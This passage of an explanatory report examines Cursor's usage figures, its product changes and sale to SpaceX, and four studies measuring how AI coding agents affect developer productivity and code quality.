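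His evidence came from Anysphere's own records. In March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user, a figure that InfoQ (2026) repeated in its report on Cursor 3. A year later it had two agent users for every Tab user. Agent usage had grown more than 15-fold, and cloud agents made 35% of the pull requests that Anysphere merged into its own code.

The number of Tab users may have tripled even as the ratio of agent users to Tab users rose fivefold. If the 15-fold growth refers to the number of users, then for every 100 agent users and 250 Tab users in March 2025, there were about 1,500 agent users and 750 Tab users a year later. The two groups can also overlap, since a programmer may ask an agent for a feature and then use Tab to tidy the result.

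A count of users also cannot show who or what wrote the code, because it counts somebody who asks the agent one question the same as somebody who runs it all day. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines of code a week, compared with about 9,000 at the 90th percentile and 30,000 to 40,000 among the top 1%. In figures from Cursor's Insights Lab, the top 10% of users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. The agent's share of the code could therefore be much higher or lower than its share of the users. A count of lines would also be misleading, since the old SQLite swarm wrote 64,305 lines where 9,908 were enough.

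The 35% figure comes closer to measuring finished work, because somebody at Anysphere accepted each of those pull requests. But a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a new feature, and Anysphere's staff have more reason than most programmers to use cloud agents.

Cursor's data for June 2026 also show that cloud agents still needed a lot of attention. About a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request, and users merged 67% of those, so roughly 22% of the conversations ended in merged code. Among conversations with 12 or more turns, over four in five led to a pull request, and users merged 59% of those, so nearly half of the conversations ended in merged code. That may be because people persist longer with tasks that are going well or matter more. Still, an agent that needs a dozen messages is less independent than the fleet of agents described in Truell's essay.

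At a Fortune conference in December 2025, Truell had warned that people who vibe code without looking at what the AI writes build on weak foundations, and that the structure eventually starts to give way as they add to it. The essay is consistent with that warning only if reviewing an agent's results includes reading enough of the code to find a weak foundation. The developers on Latent Space thought reviewing a video was not enough.

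Latent Space drew a stronger conclusion from the usage figures, reporting an "overwhelming consensus" in Silicon Valley that "the IDE is Dead". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a full code editor of the kind Cursor began as. Latent Space wrote that the claim had been a gut feeling in November and that it now had data. The data show that more people used agents than Tab, but many of those people were using an agent inside the editor and still needed somewhere to read its changes.

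### Cursor 3, Projects and the sale to SpaceX

Anysphere also kept its editor when it introduced Cursor 3 in April 2026. The company built the new interface from scratch around agents, but users could switch back to the editor at any time. In *Meet the new Cursor*, founders Truell and Asif wrote that engineers were still "micromanaging individual agents" across too many windows. Cursor 3 put all of a user's agents in one sidebar, including those started from a phone or Slack. A user could move a cloud agent's work to a laptop to test it, or send local work to the cloud before closing the laptop.

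For some people this weakened the reason to choose Cursor. Changkun, a programmer who explained a choice of coding tool on a personal blog, found that generating more code often just moved the bottleneck from writing to reviewing. Changkun began comparing Cursor with Claude and Copilot once chat had replaced the editor as the centre of the product.

Anysphere launched Projects in beta on 10 September 2026, and it took over some of the management of agents. The user talks to a coordinator agent, which writes no code itself but delegates to other agents, potentially thousands. Lindh explained in *Introducing Projects* that all the agents share a set of files, so if one works out how to test a service, later ones can follow its notes. The coordinator can also act without a prompt, for example when a bug report appears in Slack. In October, Anysphere gave customers a framework for defining such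 event-driven agents in code. Its own review tool, Bugbot, uses the same framework, according to Lalkaka in *Introducing the Agent SDK*.

Lindh reported that Anysphere's staff merged 30% more pull requests when they were new to Projects, and six times as many if they worked mainly in it. The second group probably includes the people whose work suits Projects best. Changing a framework across a large codebase can also take hundreds of similar pull requests, which raises the count without a matching rise in finished features. According to the article, people check each pull request closely at first, then check less often as the fixes hold up. One engineer's project was heading for 20 to 100 pull requests a day, and the engineer looked only where attention seemed necessary, unlike Truell's programmer "in the driver's seat", who had made every small decision.

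By then Anysphere belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had also taken over his AI company, xAI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that in April SpaceX had obtained the right either to buy Anysphere for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. The deal gave Anysphere access to SpaceX's hardware for training new models from scratch, which could end its reliance on Moonshot. An early result was Grok 4.5, the first Grok model the two companies trained together, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

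SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, paying in shares at an implied value of $60 billion. These terms come from SpaceX's financial filing, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). The filing also listed $608 million of revenue from Cursor between the purchase and the end of September.

The sale put users' choice of models in doubt. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between model companies. In August, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models from 12 November. IDC (2026) attributed the dispute to distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI used OpenAI's output to train Grok, against OpenAI's terms, and SpaceX now controlled both Grok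 and Cursor. OpenAI had not accused Cursor itself of misuse.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, a name it already used for its own terminal coding tool. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the terminal tool kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's agent harness and supports Anthropic, Google and open-weights models. It can also import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions started there or in OpenAI's Codex.

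Users kept the editor, their existing agent sessions and their choice of outside models. OpenAI's models remained available after 12 November under an extension with no announced end date. The larger change was a rewritten agent window that no longer depends on VS Code's internals. SpaceX told users that the window responds three times as fast and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once, 凤凰网 reported. A small team had expected the rewrite to take months but finished it in weeks using Grok Build's own agents. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, saw verification becoming the biggest bottleneck in this kind of development. The window entered public testing when the name changed, and SpaceX planned to extend it to more users over the following weeks.

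## What studies of Cursor users measured, 2025 to 2026

Anysphere's own figures are counts of users, messages and merged pull requests. Estimating how much the same people would have done without an agent requires a comparison group. Between July 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four studies that had one. Three covered people using Cursor, and the fourth covered similar tools from other companies.

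### A randomised trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 open-source developers, run between February and June 2025. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

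METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial, paid the developers $150 an hour, offered them Cursor Pro subscriptions and gave them basic training. On tasks where AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and used Cursor's chat or agent in a majority of these tasks.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers wanted to know the change in time per task:

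(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics forecast a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning forecast 38%.

The developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens, which gave the researchers some idea of how they spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up the model's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and wrote the code by hand.

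The developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down. They probably kept using it partly because they thought it was helping, and some also said working with it took less effort.

The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers already knew how to do. One developer said that in a specialised part of the code "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, using Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

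Critics also attributed the result to the developers' inexperience with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before the trial. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes Simon Willison's view that the trial mainly showed how long these tools take to learn. The one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, Quentin Anthony, worked 38% faster with AI. Anthony attributed this less to skill than to habits, such as setting a time limit on each attempt with the model. Anthony also used AI only for work it did well, such as writing tests, and avoided it when writing low-level code for graphics chips.

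Becker and colleagues considered this objection in their paper. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is good evidence against a short learning curve, but it cannot rule out a long one, because only one person had passed 50 hours. The researchers accepted that much more experience might make people faster.

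METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
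| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that its estimates were too low. Some developers had refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which are the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

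METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Agents made the measurements less reliable too, because developers often worked on something else while the agent ran and then struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to social media posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The second trial is also less specific to Cursor, because many open-source developers had started using Claude Code and Codex by then.

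### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025 and later revised) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It followed projects over several months, which a trial of two-hour tasks cannot do. The study dated each project's adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file, and most of these dates fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

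Comparing each project before and after adoption would not be enough, because a team that tries a new tool may already be getting busier. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change that happened in similar projects anyway. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines a month before adopting Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is:

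(1,500 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000) = 300 lines a month

The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor, which nobody can check directly. He et al. made this assumption more plausible by matching projects on programming language and recent activity, and they found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption.

In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes). Commits were still about 15% higher in the second month. After that, the gain in speed had gone. The averages for the whole period after adoption were:

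| Outcome | Average change |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings | +30% |
| Complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not statistically significant) |

The warnings were the kind a linter gives, and some would have been false alarms. Complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow. Unlike the gain in speed, the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

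Much of the increase came from projects getting bigger. When the researchers adjusted for project size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher, meaning the code was somewhat harder to follow.

He and colleagues also estimated that warnings and complexity slow down later work, but this is unlikely to be the main reason the speed gain disappeared. By their calculation, complexity would have had to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out the gain. They thought many developers had probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, become frustrated and used it less. Projects did keep a speed gain in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor configuration file. This is only weak evidence that continued use preserves the gain, because people may edit that file mostly when they are busy with the project anyway.

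The study's main weakness is that a configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how many people used it or for how long. Developers in the comparison group may also have been using Copilot or ChatGPT. Half of the projects had only three contributors or fewer. The study also cannot separate the agent from the Composer panel, which many of these projects used when they first made larger edits with Cursor. The main results were much the same whether projects adopted Cursor before or after the agent came out.

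### Merged changes at companies

In November 2025, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago published a working paper on organisations' use of Cursor. Sarkar had usage data from 1,000 organisations, but the main result comes from 32, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Of these, 24 had access to Cursor and eight, the comparison group, did not. After Anysphere made Agent the default, the 24 merged 39% more pull requests a week than the comparison group's trend would predict.

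Of the four studies, Sarkar's comes closest to measuring the agent's own effect, because the 24 organisations were already using Cursor, with Tab and chat, before the agent came out. A better model could still explain part of the increase, since Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month that Agent became the default.

The comparison group's size is a bigger problem, because it has only eight organisations. If each counts equally and one halves its merging for reasons unrelated to the agent, the group's average falls by about six percentage points, and the agent looks better by the same amount.

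The increase in pull requests does not seem to come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces. Plushcap, summarising Anysphere's post about the study, reports that the average number of lines and files in each merged pull request stayed stable. Sarkar also found no significant change over the next six months in the share of changes that teams reverted, or undid. The share of bug fixes fell, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). These results suggest that the code mostly worked, but they are weaker evidence that it was easy to maintain, since teams seldom undo a working change just because the code is hard to follow.

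Experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often, with a 6% higher acceptance rate for every additional 6.6 years of work experience. With autocomplete, less experienced people accept more suggestions. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership attributes the difference to experienced developers knowing how to define a task and judge the result. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

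This explanation is reasonable, but acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they are unlikely to be better at judging code. They may have asked for easier things or checked the results less closely.

Anysphere supplied the data from its own platform, and State of AI's *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies* criticised the study for relying on it and for covering only 15 weeks after the agent became the default. Anysphere publicised the findings, though its president, Oskar Schulz, cautioned that there was not yet a "single definitive metric" for AI's economic effect on software engineering, as LeadDev reported.

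The company later worked with Sarkar on a second study, of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reported in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Complex requests grew by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Requests for help with code review grew by 51%, which fits the complaint that agents move work from writing code to checking it. The study counted requests, so it cannot show whether users finished more work.

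### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from the first lines of code to the release of a new version. The data cover autocomplete from GitHub Copilot, interactive agents from Copilot, Claude and Codex, and autonomous agents from Copilot and Codex, but they do not cover Cursor. The interactive agents work alongside the developer, as Cursor's does in the editor, and the autonomous ones resemble Cursor's cloud agents.

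By 2025, developers with no visible AI use might well have been using AI privately, which would have made them an unreliable comparison group. The researchers therefore matched each new user of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. To check whether other changes over that year could explain the results, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. They also found no difference between the two groups' trends before adoption.

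Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to about 140%, and with autonomous agents it reached 180%. The agents themselves made some of the commits in the last increase.

The gains were much smaller for finished work. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The drop is even steeper for interactive agents alone:

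| Output | Increase from interactive agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents raised them by a further 20%. Together, these account for the full 30% increase (1.10 × 1.20 ≈ 1.32), so it isn't evidence that autonomous agents lead to more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work people still do after the code is written. Suppose a release takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of review, testing and packaging. A tool that cuts the coding to two hours reduces the total from 40 hours to 22. Even if coding took no time, the team could only double its output. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer told MIT Sloan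 that some of the bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that AI does badly.

They also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

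The study's main gap is that it omits software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is much of the work Cursor's corporate customers do. The researchers could also judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

### How the results fit together

The four main results look contradictory partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Whose work | Tools and period | Result |
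|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 16 developers who knew their projects very well | Mostly Cursor, February to June 2025 | 19% more time |
| Lines added | 806 open-source projects | Cursor, January 2024 to August 2025 | 29% more on average, with the gain in the first two months |
| Merged pull requests | 24 organisations | Cursor's agent, 2025 | 39% more |
| Releases | More than 100,000 GitHub developers | Copilot, Claude and Codex, 2022 to 2026 | 30% more |

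In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer with AI, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24). Counting lines would therefore have shown a productivity gain from the same work in which Becker and colleagues found a loss.

A team can also merge more pull requests even when each one takes longer. If a task takes 70 minutes with an agent instead of 60, but the developer is free for 30 of them, the developer can start something else. This would have made little difference in early 2025, when the developers in METR's study spent 4% of their time waiting. It matters more with agents that run for an hour on another machine. People may also use agents for jobs they would otherwise have left undone, or designers may use them to make changes they would once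 have asked an engineer to make.

The findings on quality are also compatible. Hao He and colleagues found that code became more complicated, while Sarkar found no increase in reverts. Code can be both complicated and correct, as was the oversized copy of SQLite that Anysphere's old swarm built with Fable 5 as planner.

The models also changed between studies. In METR's first trial, developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on projects they knew unusually well. The result is a poor guide to what the same people could do with the models of late 2026, and METR's second trial found weak evidence of a speedup.

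The gain in speed faded within two months in open-source projects but apparently not in Sarkar's organisations, and the studies' different measures do not explain why. Employees may have kept using the agent while volunteers stopped. But a large gain in the first two months could also have raised the 15-week average for Sarkar's organisations, even if no gain remained by the end. Anysphere has the records to check this, because many of those organisations have presumably kept using Cursor since.
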